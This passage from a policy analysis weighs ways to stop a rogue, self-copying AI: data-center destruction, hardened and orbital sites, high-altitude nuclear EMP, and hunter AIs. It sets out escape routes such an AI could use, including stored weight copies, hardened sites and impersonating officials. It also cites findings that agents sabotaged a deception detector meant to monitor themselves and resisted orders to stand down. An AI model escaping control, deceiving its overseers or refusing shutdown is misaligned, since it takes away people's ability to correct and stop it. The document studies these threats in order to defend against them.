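| Large site in an unwilling country without nuclear weapons | Easy | It would stop the copies there without the owner's help | Air defenses, and war with the country or its allies |
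| Large site in a rival nuclear state | Fairly easy | The same | Nuclear war |
| Hardened site underground or in a mountain | Often possible during construction | Possibly nothing, if the chips survive | Rock and concrete |
| Rented room or small business | Hard | Little, since police could enter once they had found it | The search |

Destruction has a clear advantage only in the second and third rows. In a friendly country, having an electrician cut the power under a court order achieves nearly everything bombing would, without damaging nearby buildings. If officials worry that the AI might regain control of the chips, workers can remove them from the building and lock them up or crush them.

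### Hardened sites

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that burying a superintelligence project would be impractical. An underground data center could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one, raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff. Cooling the world's largest supercomputer underground would be especially difficult, as would adding ten times as many chips later.

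These arguments concern the largest supercomputers. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that smaller underground sites are much easier to cool, and a rogue AI would need only a small one. A disused mine with 1 megawatt of power for computing could run 45 copies of the AI. Operators in the United States, China and Europe have already put data centers in old mines, caves and Cold War bunkers.

The Iranian attacks will probably make hardened sites more common. The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus at a single site in Abu Dhabi, but officials now expect to spread most of it across the country, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). They are considering putting some data centers underground and the most sensitive ones inside mountains, and they plan to add blast-resistant concrete, air defenses, and extra backup power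 and cooling. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says work is progressing as planned.

If other governments follow, they will protect their data centers from ordinary enemies but make a rogue AI harder to stop. A mountain site with its own power and cooling is close to what a rogue AI would choose. Governments could reduce this risk by equipping these sites with hand-operated shutoffs like those described above for large grid connections, but someone would have to be inside the mountain, or able to get in, to use them.

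### Data centers in orbit

Some future data centers may be in orbit. On November 25, 2026, the US government authorized SpaceX to launch up to one million satellites for a network of orbital data centers called Starmind, as Digital Journal reported in *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). The satellites would be 70 to 75 meters in size and orbit at altitudes of 500 to 1,002 kilometers, according to Szondy (2026) in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*.

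A fleet like this would be largely out of reach of the measures covered so far. The satellites would run on sunlight and could exchange data without ground cables. Their operator could turn them off by radio or steer them into the atmosphere to burn up, but only while it still controlled them. Shooting them down would be a poor substitute. With thousands of satellites in similar orbits, debris from the first few could hit others, including those needed for emergency communication after an internet shutdown.

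Data centers in orbit are not yet a practical problem. In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) notes that the license sets its first deadline in 2033 and expects a pilot fleet at most by then, because of limits on launches, cooling and the life of chips in orbit. SpaceX says its goal would take thousands of launches a year. It has approval for about 145 a year of Starship, the rocket it would use, which has reached orbit only twice. Canales used to work for Viasat, a satellite company that petitioned the regulator in the case, but the large gap in launch numbers supports his conclusion independently. Regulators therefore have several years to require that each satellite carry a separate shutdown receiver that the onboard computers cannot override.

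### What it would cost

The first phase of the UAE campus, a 1-gigawatt cluster, is expected to cost $30 billion. Epoch AI's 86 sites would use nearly 10 gigawatts if they held 44% of the chips sold by the end of 2025, so replacing them at that price would cost about $290 billion. Replacing all the chips sold by then, equivalent to 20 million H100s, would cost about $660 billion. The stock has grown a lot since, so replacing it today could cost two or three times as much, though newer chips provide more computing power for the money.

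The industry already spends sums on this scale. According to Haranas, Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, most of it for new infrastructure. How quickly factories could replace the chips matters more than the money.

Undamaged factories could replace destroyed AI chips quickly. The world's stock of AI chips tripled in 2025, so two thirds of the chips in use at the end of that year were new. At that year's pace of production, replacing 44% of that stock would take about eight months, and replacing 90% would take about 16 months. New buildings, power connections and cooling systems would probably take longer, as Amazon's experience in Bahrain suggests.

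Chip replacement is a serious problem for attacks on a rival's AI project, because the rival wants to rebuild. It is less of a problem with a rogue AI, because the attacker and the data center's owner would both want to keep new chips away from the AI and could store them in warehouses until the search for surviving copies was over. Those copies are a greater danger than the replacement chips.

A government could also attack the chip factories, which would do far more to prevent destroyed chips from being replaced. Fewer than a dozen plants, most of them in Taiwan, make and package nearly all advanced AI chips, and rebuilding the plants would take years. But an entrenched AI already has all the chips it needs, while people would lose the means to replace the ones they had destroyed. Some of the companies that run these plants also make chips for phones, cars and medical equipment.

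The loss of cloud services would hurt sooner than the loss of hardware. Customers paid AWS $42.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $460 million a day. They would lose at least that much if AWS disappeared, since a bank that can't process payments loses much more than its cloud bill. The attacks on three sites in the Gulf disrupted daily life for millions of people even though most of the world's cloud was still available to take over the work. If many regions failed together, customers would have nowhere to move their work. Much of the data would be lost permanently, including the records of companies whose only backup was with the same provider.

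Destroying data centers could do the most harm by starting a war. The chips shipped to China, roughly a tenth of the total, could run about 100,000 copies of the AI, and an American attack on them would be an attack on a nuclear power. Wildeford and Delaney note that even a damaging cyberattack might bring a nuclear response, since the US government's 2018 nuclear policy allowed for one. They also warn that an advanced AI could imitate another country's methods, which would make it hard to know whom to blame. A rogue AI could use such imitation to start a war between the countries hunting it.

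If the United States bombed Chinese data centers to stop a rogue AI, the Chinese government would have good reason to doubt the stated motive. The attack would look the same as one meant to cripple Chinese AI while American data centers kept running. The United States could make its intentions more believable by shutting down its own data centers first and letting Chinese inspectors watch. But if the two governments trusted each other enough to arrange that, China could probably shut down its own data centers too, making the bombing unnecessary.

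## High-altitude electromagnetic pulse

A high-altitude electromagnetic pulse (HEMP) reaches every place on the ground within sight of the nuclear explosion that causes it. It appeals to some people as a way to stop a rogue AI because it covers whole regions at once, so nobody would have to find the buildings where the AI is running. Vermeer knows of few other ways for one country to cause such damage worldwide so quickly, but told Vox that people propose "these wild options" without asking whether they would work or would create as many problems as they solve. HEMP would work poorly against a rogue AI and would create serious problems of its own.

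### Three pulses from one explosion

The explosion produces three pulses in quick succession, which engineers call E1, E2 and E3.

E1 begins with gamma rays, which are like X-rays but carry more energy. Savage, Gilbert and Radasky (2010) explain in *The Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) and Its Impact* that the gamma rays hit the air about 20 to 40 kilometers above the ground and knock electrons out of its molecules. The Earth's magnetic field bends the paths of these electrons the same way, so together they act like the current in an enormous antenna and send a radio pulse to the ground.

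The pulse is extremely strong and short. The standard waveform that engineers use for testing peaks at 50,000 volts per meter and lasts about 23 billionths of a second. It carries little energy. Savage and colleagues calculate that a 10-kilowatt FM radio station a mile away delivers as much to a given spot about every three minutes. E1 does damage by delivering that energy almost instantly, which puts a sudden high voltage on any wire it meets and on whatever the wire is connected to. It does not hurt people directly. Pry (2014), who had worked for the congressional commission on electromagnetic pulse, told Congress that it passes through the body like a radio wave.

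E2 follows and resembles the effect of a nearby lightning strike. Its field is about 500 times weaker than E1's.

E3 is slower still. The explosion and its hot debris disturb the Earth's magnetic field, and the changing field drives currents through the ground and long conductors such as power lines. Severe solar storms drive similar currents, and one blacked out Quebec for about nine hours in March 1989.

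The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for electric utilities, has studied all three pulses. The table combines figures from Horton's *EPRI Electromagnetic Pulse Research Overview* (2019) and EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*.

| | E1 | E2 | E3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Less than a millionth of a second | Up to about a hundredth of a second | One second to several minutes |
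| Field at the worst location | 50,000 volts per meter | 100 volts per meter | Tens of volts per kilometer |
| Main danger | Electronics and the cables attached to them | Little, according to EPRI | Power lines and transformers |

An E3 field of 20 volts per kilometer can put 2,000 volts along a 100-kilometer power line, but only 0.0002 volts across a one-centimeter wire. E3 therefore threatens grids but cannot directly harm a chip. Pry likewise notes that E3 cannot enter a personal computer or a car directly. E1 does threaten chips, and it can also damage the electronic relays that protect the grid, which detect faults and signal breakers to open. Vermeer's plan relies on E1 to destroy the AI's hardware and treats E3 mainly as collateral damage, though a later plan might use E3 deliberately to cut the AI's power.

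### How much voltage would reach a chip

At E1's peak, a short wire lined up with the field picks up about 50,000 volts per meter of its length. A one-centimeter conductor, such as a metal track on a circuit board, would pick up about 500 volts. Vermeer thinks this could permanently damage small components connected to it, most of which normally run on a few volts.

But most computers are indoors. Engineers measure shielding in decibels, and every 20 decibels cuts the field to a tenth. According to Vermeer, a building with metal siding and no windows provides 20 decibels of shielding, which would reduce the 500 volts to 50. Masonry and concrete provide less, but still significant, shielding.

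| Shielding | Field inside | Voltage on 1 centimeter | Voltage on 10 centimeters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50,000 volts per meter | 500 | 5,000 |
| 20 decibels | 5,000 volts per meter | 50 | 500 |
| 40 decibels | 500 volts per meter | 5 | 50 |

The top row applies only to the worst location. In an example from Savage and colleagues, the average field over the whole exposed area is about a tenth of the peak. The second row would therefore apply to an unshielded computer in an average location, and the third row to one inside a metal building.

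Equipment can be less protected than these numbers suggest, because a copper cable that passes through the wall brings the voltage inside. Savage and colleagues regard cables as the main way for E1 to reach electronics. They calculate an average of roughly 2,000 to 6,000 volts on a 100-meter stretch of overhead power line, depending on the height of the explosion. For 100-meter control cables lying on the ground, the average is 380 to 780 volts, but a fair number of cables reach thousands of volts. Fiber-optic cables without metal parts avoid this problem because they carry no current.

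The voltage needed to destroy a device is hard to predict. In the tests that Savage and colleagues describe, damage typically began at several thousand volts, but some devices failed below 1,000 and others survived the strongest pulse the test equipment could produce, typically about 5,000 volts. A device is more vulnerable when it is switched on, because the pulse can open a path for the device's own power supply to burn out a component. Many devices would only malfunction until somebody restarted them, so a rogue AI could load its weights from the disk again after an interruption of minutes.

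### How much ground one explosion covers

E1 travels in straight lines, so a higher explosion can reach more of the Earth's surface. An explosion at 100 kilometers would expose about 4 million square kilometers, or half the area of the contiguous United States, according to the EMP Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2008). But greater height also weakens the field. Vermeer says that an explosion generally has to be below 100 kilometers to produce the peak field on the ground, and that most of the exposed area still gets less than half of that. A more powerful bomb would not solve this, because the field grows little beyond a certain level.

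Vermeer estimates that each explosion would produce a strong field (more than 75% of the peak) over only about 100,000 square kilometers, roughly the size of Kentucky and a fortieth of the area the Commission describes. Dividing a larger area by 100,000 square kilometers gives the number of explosions needed to cover it.

| Area to cover with a strong field | Square kilometers | Explosions |
|---|---|---|
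| Contiguous United States | 8 million | 80 (Vermeer gives a range of 50 to 100) |
| A tenth of the world's land | 15 million | 150 |
| All of the world's land | 150 million | 1,500 |

The estimate is rough, since Vermeer read the area off one diagram of an example explosion. The true number is probably higher, because the strong field in that diagram covers a smile-shaped strip to one side of the explosion, and strips of that shape do not fit together without gaps or overlaps.

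The explosions could not all happen at once either. Each one leaves the air electrically charged, and Vermeer says the air would need time to recover before the next explosion could produce a full pulse. Nobody knows how long recovery would take. If it took ten minutes after each explosion, 80 explosions would take about 13 hours. Explosions far apart might not need this delay, which would shorten the total. Even so, an AI the size of Kimi K3 needs only 21 minutes to send its weights over a fast data center link, so it could use the first pauses to move to places that had already been hit or were unlikely to be hit.

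Pry testified that a single weapon could cause catastrophic damage across the entire contiguous United States. This is consistent with the arithmetic above because he includes the damage to society from the loss of water, food and banking that would follow if the grid failed, while Vermeer counts the area where the field is strong enough to have a good chance of destroying electronics. One explosion could black out a large part of the country and leave most of its computers intact, which would be terrible for people fighting an AI with its own generators.

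### The explosions of 1962

The only direct evidence comes from a few tests, all more than sixty years old. On July 9, 1962, the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton bomb 400 kilometers above the Pacific in a test called Starfish Prime. Hawaii was about 1,400 kilometers away, not far from the edge of the exposed area. Burglar alarms and air raid sirens went off, a microwave telephone link failed, and some street lights went out while others came on. Savage and colleagues report a later analysis, which estimated that the pulse put 140 amperes through the strings of lights that failed, when 14 would have been enough.

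Physicists had badly underestimated the pulse. Some of their instruments went off the scale and recorded nothing useful, and nobody had an adequate theory of E1 until the mid-1960s.

The Soviet Union carried out its tests over land that same year. A Russian scientist, Vladimir Loborev, described the effects publicly in 1994. An overhead communication line failed, as did a buried one more than 600 kilometers from the point below the explosion. Power line insulators broke, and some lines fell to the ground. Diesel generators, which data centers use for backup power, also failed. Savage and colleagues attribute the insulator and generator damage to E1, and think the slower pulses contributed to the communication line failures.

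Starfish Prime also damaged satellites, mostly through radiation rather than the pulse. Electrons from the explosion became trapped in the Earth's magnetic field and formed an artificial radiation belt. The belt damaged Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and Telstar, a communications satellite launched the day after the test. In October 1962 the US Air Force launched a satellite to measure the radiation, which turned out to be fading much more slowly than expected.

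Dozens of such explosions today could ruin many of the thousands of satellites in low orbit. They might also damage future orbital data centers like SpaceX's, which the other measures can hardly reach. But people would lose satellite internet and emergency communications just after losing much of the network on the ground.

The tests are a poor guide to how a pulse would affect modern electronics. The equipment of 1962 used vacuum tubes and heavy mechanical switches, which can take far more voltage than a microchip, but it lacked the built-in protection against static electricity that many devices now have. Vermeer expects this protection to reduce the damage from E1, but by an amount that varies widely between devices.

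### Why the experts disagree about the damage

Congress created the EMP Commission to study what a HEMP attack could do to the United States. The Commission used a simulated pulse to test the kinds of electronic control systems that run power plants, pipelines and factories, and every system it tested failed in some way. On a single device, one port might malfunction, another might be physically damaged, and a third might still work. Some controllers kept running but reported false readings.

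The simulator did not fully reproduce a real pulse, so the Commission estimated the difference. It calculated that a 200-foot network cable would pick up about seven times as much current as the 25-foot cable in its tests. The failures occurred at currents near the low end of what it expected in ordinary network cables, which suggests that a real pulse could do more damage than the simulated one.

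The Commission worried most that thousands of devices would fail at once. Utilities design their systems to survive one failure at a time. After a HEMP, as in a blackout across many countries, they could not borrow repair crews from their neighbors. Some large grid components come from abroad and normally take up to a year to arrive. The Commission concluded that parts of the grid could stay down for months, or a year or more, and that many people might die.

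EPRI (2019) reached a milder conclusion after three years of laboratory tests and modeling, based partly on scenarios from Los Alamos National Laboratory. It found that E3 alone could black out several states but would be too brief to cause immediate, widespread damage to transformers, which are among the hardest parts of the grid to replace. E1 could damage electronic relays in substations, making power much harder to restore. Power Magazine reported that EPRI's research did not support warnings of a nationwide blackout lasting months or years.

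The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force, a group of military, government, academic and industry specialists, objected strongly to EPRI's report. According to *Electromagnetic Pulse Threats to America's Electric Grid* (2019), the essay version of its critique, nearly 200 of them met that spring and began a full review of the report. In its *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019), the task force warned that the United States would not get effective protection if policymakers relied on EPRI's methods and conclusions.

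Damage estimates depend heavily on how much voltage relays and other devices can withstand. In the tests that Savage and colleagues describe, this varied a lot with the model and the manufacturer, and longer pulses caused damage more easily. In a strong field, many control cables could pick up enough voltage to destroy a device that fails at 1,000 volts, but far fewer could destroy one that withstands 5,000. Two laboratories that tested different devices could therefore reach different conclusions and both be correct.

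EPRI and the Commission also answered different questions. EPRI studied the high-voltage transmission system. *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, by the Edison Electric Institute, the utilities' trade association, notes that the study modeled a single explosion. The Commission looked at everything that depends on electricity and at how one failure leads to another. Randy Horton of EPRI said in EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* that nobody should conclude EPRI had solved the problem, because a HEMP "would hit everything." EPRI's results therefore cannot rule out a long national crisis, especially after the dozens of explosions that Vermeer considers.

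Neither side is entirely disinterested. More than 60 utilities supported EPRI's study, and utilities would have to pay for much of the protection. The pessimists are less independent of one another than they appear, because Savage and colleagues worked for Metatech, which did research for the Commission. Vermeer relies mainly on their physics but is more doubtful than the Commission about how much damage a pulse would do in real conditions.

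Newer work has made the estimates more detailed without settling the dispute. EPRI's earlier studies used simple models of a single cable or overhead line. By November 2020, EPRI could model a whole substation in three dimensions and was working with utilities to protect 19 substations. It had finished assessing 14, and a Houston utility had put one protected control system into service. That system, which sits in a shielded enclosure and communicates through fiber-optic cables, withstood pulses of 50,000 volts per meter in EPRI's tests. *Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Effects on Transient Voltage Surge Suppressors*, by Llanes, Halligan and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, reports tests of devices that protect substations from lightning, which were done because nobody knew how the devices would respond to the much faster E1.

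This work is meant to protect the grid from an enemy, but it would also make a HEMP less effective against an AI that needed the grid. Data center owners could use the same methods. The tests covered relays, controllers and ordinary office computers, but not racks of AI chips, so the damage to the AI's own hardware is more uncertain than the damage to the grid.

### Would the AI's hardware fail?

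Vermeer names four conditions that would all have to hold before a HEMP made sense. First, it would have to do enough damage to key electronics in the strongest part of the field. Vermeer considers this highly uncertain and sees no practical way to find out without setting off a real one. Such a test would violate the 1963 treaty banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere and in space.

The pulses would also have to destroy almost every chip to stop an AI that can run on 20 of them. If they permanently destroyed 90% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, the rest could still run 100,000 copies of a model the size of Kimi K3. Destroying 99% would leave enough for 10,000 copies, and destroying 99.9% would leave enough for 1,000. In the Commission's tests, parts of the same device survived while others failed, which makes such thorough destruction seem very unlikely. An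 unplugged hard drive in a metal cabinet has no long cables and no power running through it, so a copy stored there would probably survive even directly under the explosion.

### Are there enough weapons?

The second condition is that the United States has enough suitable weapons and the means to deliver them. Vermeer assumes that it has both for a small number of targets, such as all the data centers in one country, but thinks a global effect would probably take hundreds of explosions.

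The United States has about 1,700 nuclear warheads deployed, so the 150 explosions needed to cover a tenth of the world's land would use about 9% of them. Covering all the land would use nearly 90% and leave few to deter other countries afterward. The military would also have to adapt weapons and plans made for other purposes during a crisis, while an AI tried to interfere.

Targeting only data centers would require fewer explosions, but each would still affect a wide area. A strong field covering 100,000 square kilometers around the data centers of northern Virginia would also cover Washington, Baltimore and Richmond. Vermeer thinks that if officials already know which data centers the AI is using, they would do better to cut the power to that cluster or region.

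### Would it hurt the AI more than it hurt people?

Vermeer's third condition is that a HEMP must harm the AI more than it harms the people fighting it, which is the same test that applies to all five measures. This would be hard because data centers, though not built to withstand a HEMP, are often better protected than the places people depend on.

| | Data center | Hospital | Home |
|---|---|---|---|
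| Walls | Often metal or concrete, with few windows | Mixed, with many windows | Often wood, which gives little shielding |
| Cables | Fiber for most long connections, copper for short ones and for power | Long copper cables to many different devices | Fed by overhead lines in many areas |
| Backup power | Batteries and generators for the whole site | Generators for essential equipment | Usually none |
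| Spare equipment | Many identical machines, so some can fail | Few spare scanners or ventilators | Little |

A data center that loses a third of its machines can keep working at two thirds of its capacity, but a hospital that loses a third of its equipment may have to close its operating rooms. Savage and colleagues expect E1 to damage some of the small transformers and insulators on local power lines in residential areas, so homes could stay without power after engineers had restored the main grid. They doubt that more than a very small fraction of cars would stop working, but drivers would soon run out of fuel if gas stations had no electricity.

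Some data centers would certainly shut down too. Their cooling systems depend on controllers similar to those that failed in the Commission's tests, and AI chips running at full power overheat within minutes without cooling. Their generators might not start, as the Soviet tests showed. An AI that had prepared could run a few racks at low power, which need much less cooling, and use spare controllers and generators it had stored in a metal shed.

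People would have to spend much more on preparation than an AI would. An AI needs to protect only a few rooms, and can do so in advance if it expects an attack, while people would have to protect every hospital, water plant and telephone exchange they could not do without. Vermeer also warns that an AI might use shielded robots, which the pulse would hardly affect, or restore itself from backups. In either case, people would have destroyed the computers, communications and power they needed to fight the AI.

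### Would other countries retaliate?

The last condition is that nobody responds with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that a HEMP launched without other governments' agreement would look to them exactly like the start of a nuclear attack, and that even American partners might retaliate. Military planners have long expected a nuclear war to begin with a HEMP, because it could disrupt the other side's communications before the main attack. A government that saw American missiles approaching would have less than half an hour to decide what they were.

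The danger would remain even if the United States detonated weapons only over its own territory and that of willing allies. The pulse from an explosion 100 kilometers up reaches about 1,100 kilometers in every direction. An explosion at that height over South Korea would expose Beijing, Vladivostok and Pyongyang, so an American nuclear weapon would affect three nuclear-armed countries without their consent. The field there would be well below its peak, but their leaders could not calmly measure it while their equipment was failing.

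The US government could explain its intentions to other governments beforehand, which Vermeer considers essential. But those governments would have to believe the message, and believe that it came from the American president and not from an AI imitating the president. The AI might also learn of the plan, and longer talks would give it more time to copy itself elsewhere or store drives in metal boxes.

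Vermeer thinks it may be extremely unlikely that all four conditions can hold, especially for a global HEMP. The conditions also conflict with each other. Destroying chips inside metal and concrete buildings would take a stronger field over more places, and so more explosions. Each additional explosion uses up another weapon, destroys more of the unshielded equipment that people rely on, and gives another government a reason to think it is under attack. Using only a few explosions would lower the risk of retaliation and leave more hospitals working, but nearly all of the AI's chips would probably survive.

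## Sending other AI systems to hunt the rogue AI

A hunter AI would delete the rogue AI and leave the computers it was running on intact. It could also delete stored copies on any disk it could reach, which an internet shutdown or a power cut cannot do. If it worked, it would cause far less damage than the other four measures. But it would have to defeat the rogue AI on computers the rogue AI already controls, and people would then have to be able to stop the hunter.

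### RAND's two designs

Vermeer describes two tools, both narrow AI systems designed with limited or no ability to act on their own. People would release them only after a rogue AI had appeared.

Digital vermin are meant to contain the rogue AI. Edward Geist, a colleague of Vermeer's at RAND, came up with the idea by imagining digital organisms that escape from a simulation into real computers. Vermin would copy themselves onto as many machines as possible and keep the processors busy with useless calculations, much as some criminals secretly use other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. A copy of the AI that needed 20 chips might have to slow down or stop if vermin occupied a few of them. But stored copies would survive, and hospitals, banks and the people fighting the AI would lose computing power too.

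Hunter AI would aim at eradication. The table lists what Vermeer thinks each tool would have to be able to do.

| | Digital vermin | Hunter AI |
|---|---|---|
| Getting in | Must break into computers and stay there, including ones the rogue AI controls | The same |
| Winning | Must change their own code fast enough to settle on new kinds of machines and hold on to computing power | Must disrupt, contain or remove an opponent that adapts and has a lot of computing power |
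| Stopping | Should ideally have a built-in kill switch | Must stay under human control or reliably share human aims |

Vermeer assumes that people could build a tool to break in, since the rogue AI would presumably have shown that an AI can do it. That seems reasonable, given how cheaply a freely downloadable model can already attack Firefox. But the rogue AI might lock the hunters out by fixing the weaknesses it had used to get in.

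Vermeer treats the vermin's kill switch as optional, because stopping the rogue AI might matter more than cleaning up afterward, and because the rogue AI might find the switch and use it. An accident at Xerox around 1980 is a good argument for including one anyway. Researchers there were experimenting with "worms," programs that spread over a network by copying themselves onto idle machines. They left a small one running overnight and returned to find that about 100 machines had crashed. They guessed that one copy had become corrupted, so that it crashed every machine it reached and kept trying to spread to others. Some of the machines were in locked rooms, but the researchers had built in an emergency command to stop every worm, and it worked. Designers could make the vermin shut down only on a command signed with a secret key, which a rogue AI would have to steal first.

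Vermeer concludes that such tools are highly speculative but seem "relatively more likely to be effective" than a HEMP or an internet shutdown. They are more precise, so people could use them without wrecking systems they need. The comparison is only a weak endorsement, because Vermeer doubts that either alternative would work.

### The control dilemma

Vermeer suspects that no hunter AI can be both strong enough to win and under human control. A hunter that has to wait for permission and stay off certain machines is at a disadvantage against an opponent with no such rules. If its makers drop the rules, they release a self-copying AI that is good at breaking into computers and might not stop when the job is done. Such a hunter would be even harder to remove than the original rogue AI, because it would have just defeated that AI.

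A separate AI could watch the hunter and block dangerous actions, but Vermeer notes that these guardrails might weaken the hunter too much. Letting a hunter help build the guardrails would also be unwise. In *SurvAIval* (2026), a study of self-preservation in AI agents, agents labeled transcripts to train a deception detector. They mislabeled deceptive transcripts in 21% of cases when the detector would monitor the agent itself, and in 7% when it would monitor another agent or a human employee.

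The same study suggests that a hunter might refuse to stand down even if it did not mind being deleted. In the episodes where agents tried to preserve something, they mentioned their own fate 37% of the time, the task 30% and other people 19%. A hunter ordered to stop could nearly always truthfully say that some copies of the rogue AI might remain. *SurvAIval* acknowledges that agents' stated reasons may not be their real ones, but their behavior changed across scenarios in ways that fit those reasons.

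The best reply to the dilemma is that a hunter can have far more computing power than its opponent. A rogue AI has to steal computing power from owners who are trying to keep it out, while governments and companies could give hunters whole data centers. Vermeer thinks the extra computing power might make up for the restrictions on a hunter, provided that it makes the hunter more capable.

In theory, the hunters could far outnumber the rogue AI's copies. If the five largest chip owners gave hunters all 14.2 million of their H100-equivalents, they could run 710,000 hunters at 20 chips each. A rogue AI that had stolen 1% of everyone else's chips would have 2,900 copies, so there would be about 245 hunters per copy. If the companies gave up only a tenth of their chips and left the rest to their customers, there would still be about 24 hunters per copy.

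If the rogue AI already held the five largest sites, it could run about 220,000 copies of itself there. The hunters' advantage would then shrink to two or three to one, even if the companies gave them everything they had left. If the owner of a captured site could still get into the building, switching off the power would be quicker than a contest between AIs. A hunter would be more useful at a site in a country that refused to act, but it would have to break in through defenses that the rogue AI controlled, and the country's government might regard the break-in as an American attack.

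Extra chips also help with only some parts of the hunt. No amount of computing power can find a copy of the rogue AI on an unplugged hard drive. Naam's doubts about large numbers of parallel agents apply to the hunting AIs as well.

### A simple race

Suppose each running copy of a rogue AI makes one more copy every day, and hunters then remove a fraction *p* of the total. For each copy running in the morning, 2(1 − *p*) are left in the evening. The number of copies falls only if 2(1 − *p*) is less than one, so *p* must be more than one half.

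| Share removed each day | Daily change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Up 20% | More than 1 million copies after 13 days |
| 50% | None | 100,000 copies for as long as the race lasts |
| 55% | Down 10% | Below one copy after 110 days |
| 60% | Down 20% | Below one copy after 52 days |
| 80% | Down 60% | Below one copy after 13 days |
| 90% | Down 80% | Below one copy after 8 days |

The growth in the top row would have to stop at about a million copies, because at 20 chips each they would use every AI chip sold by the end of 2025. At 60%, the hunters would have to remove about 600,000 copies to get rid of the original 100,000, because the survivors keep copying themselves.

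"Below one copy" is an average, so the AI may still be running. If each copy survives or fails independently each day, there is about a one-in-three chance that at least one is still running on day 52. That chance doesn't fall to 1% until day 69.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the copies double daily. If they doubled twice a day, hunters would have to remove more than 75% of them daily. If they doubled once a week, removing about 10% a day would be enough. Hunters have less to remove when copying is slower, which is a good reason to use them alongside a network shutdown.

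A bigger weakness of the calculation is that it gives every copy the same chance of being found. Suppose that 1% of the copies are in places where hunters remove only 40% a day, and that these copies spread only to similar places. The total at first falls from 100,000 to about 16,000 on day 12, and officials might well announce that they are winning. But by then most of the remaining copies are in the hard-to-search places, where their number grows by 20% a day, and the total passes 100,000 again on day 26. Hunters therefore have to remove more than half of the copies a day in every place the AI can hide, not just on average.

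Evidence on AI in cyber defense gives some reason to expect such blind spots. In the Anthropic test described earlier, the monitoring missed the same half of the attacks every time, so repeating the search did not catch them. Finding a file of weights is a different task from spotting an attack, and a purpose-built hunter might do much better. But if it failed on the same kinds of machine every time, more hunters of the same design would miss those machines too.

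The race also leaves out stored copies. If the hunters miss one and the hunt ends once the last running copy is gone, someone could later load the stored copy. If the AI again doubled every day, it would pass 100,000 copies after 17 days. If the hunters were still running and removing 60% of copies a day, the new outbreak would have about an 80% chance of dying out within five days. The hunters would therefore have to keep running, and people would have to keep them under control, for as long as anyone might have a stored copy, which could be years.

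Having people approve every deletion might not take an enormous staff. Hunters removing 60% would delete 120,000 copies on the first day. At one minute each, approving these deletions would take 2,000 hours, or 250 people on eight-hour shifts, which most governments could provide. But a minute is not long enough to check whether a deletion would crash a hospital's computers, and the copy could use the delay to move.

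### Programs that have hunted other programs

The idea of a hunter program is almost as old as computer networks. In 1971 Bob Thomas, a programmer at the American company BBN, wrote Creeper, which moved between computers on the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet. It only printed a message daring people to catch it. Thomas's colleague Ray Tomlinson made a version that copied itself, then wrote Reaper, which moved through the network to find and shut down copies of Creeper. Tomlinson later said the experiment had no unintended effects. But Creeper could run on at most 28 machines, their operators knew about the experiment, and Creeper did nothing to resist removal.

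The Welchia worm of August 2003 is a better warning. Its unknown author released it, without permission, to remove Blaster, a harmful worm that was then infecting Windows computers. Welchia entered through the same weakness, deleted Blaster, and tried to install Microsoft's patch for that weakness. Its author also programmed it to delete itself after 120 days or on January 1, 2004, whichever came first.

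Welchia removed Blaster, but its searches flooded networks with traffic. Time's *Attack Of The World Wide Worms* explains that too many computers downloading the repair at once could also bring down a large company's network. The best-known case was the network that the US Navy shared with the Marine Corps. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reports that web services on 50,000 computers almost stopped. Nextgov's *Virus worms into NMCI* (2003) gives a milder account, in which many users lost email and internet access but could still use the programs on their own computers.

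Welchia was written to remove the Blaster worm, but it damaged the Navy's network, which did not have Blaster. The Navy's antivirus software already recognized Blaster, and staff were still testing Microsoft's patch because earlier ones had caused trouble. The Navy's contractor told Information Security News that Welchia used so much bandwidth that staff had difficulty sending out the software to remove it. Nicholas Weaver (2003), a computer scientist at Berkeley, wrote on a security mailing list that the episode should be the "final nail in the coffin" for defensive worms.

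A hunter AI could search more intelligently than Welchia, which tried one address after another. Its designers could limit how much traffic it produced, though that would slow the hunt. Welchia's expiry date is worth adopting, but a rogue AI that knew the date could keep a copy of itself stored somewhere safe until then.

Hunting can also make the target change faster. In 2004 some versions of the Netsky worm removed two rival worms, Bagle and MyDoom, and Netsky's code contained insults aimed at their authors. All three worms' authors kept releasing new versions, and by June there were about 28 of Bagle, 29 of Netsky and 10 of MyDoom. People wrote all of these by hand, but a rogue AI might produce new versions of itself, or at least of the software it used to spread, in hours.

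Police forces have had more success removing malware (harmful software) remotely with court approval. In January 2021 they took over servers that controlled Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware on victims' computers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Emotet Botnet Disrupted in International Cyber Operation*, Emotet had infected about 1.6 million computers in less than ten months. The police put their own file on the servers, and the infected computers downloaded it as a routine Emotet update. The file cut the criminals off from the computers but did not remove any other malware they had installed.

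The file also instructed Emotet to uninstall itself on April 25. SearchSecurity's *Remaining Emotet infections uninstalled by German police* reports that Germany's federal police led the operation. About a million infected systems remained by then, according to WaterISAC's *Emotet Effectively Exhausted* (2021). Yet The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* reports that Emotet was running again less than ten months after the police had seized its servers. The police had cleaned nearly every computer, but somebody still had the means to restart Emotet, much as a rogue AI could start again from a single stored copy.

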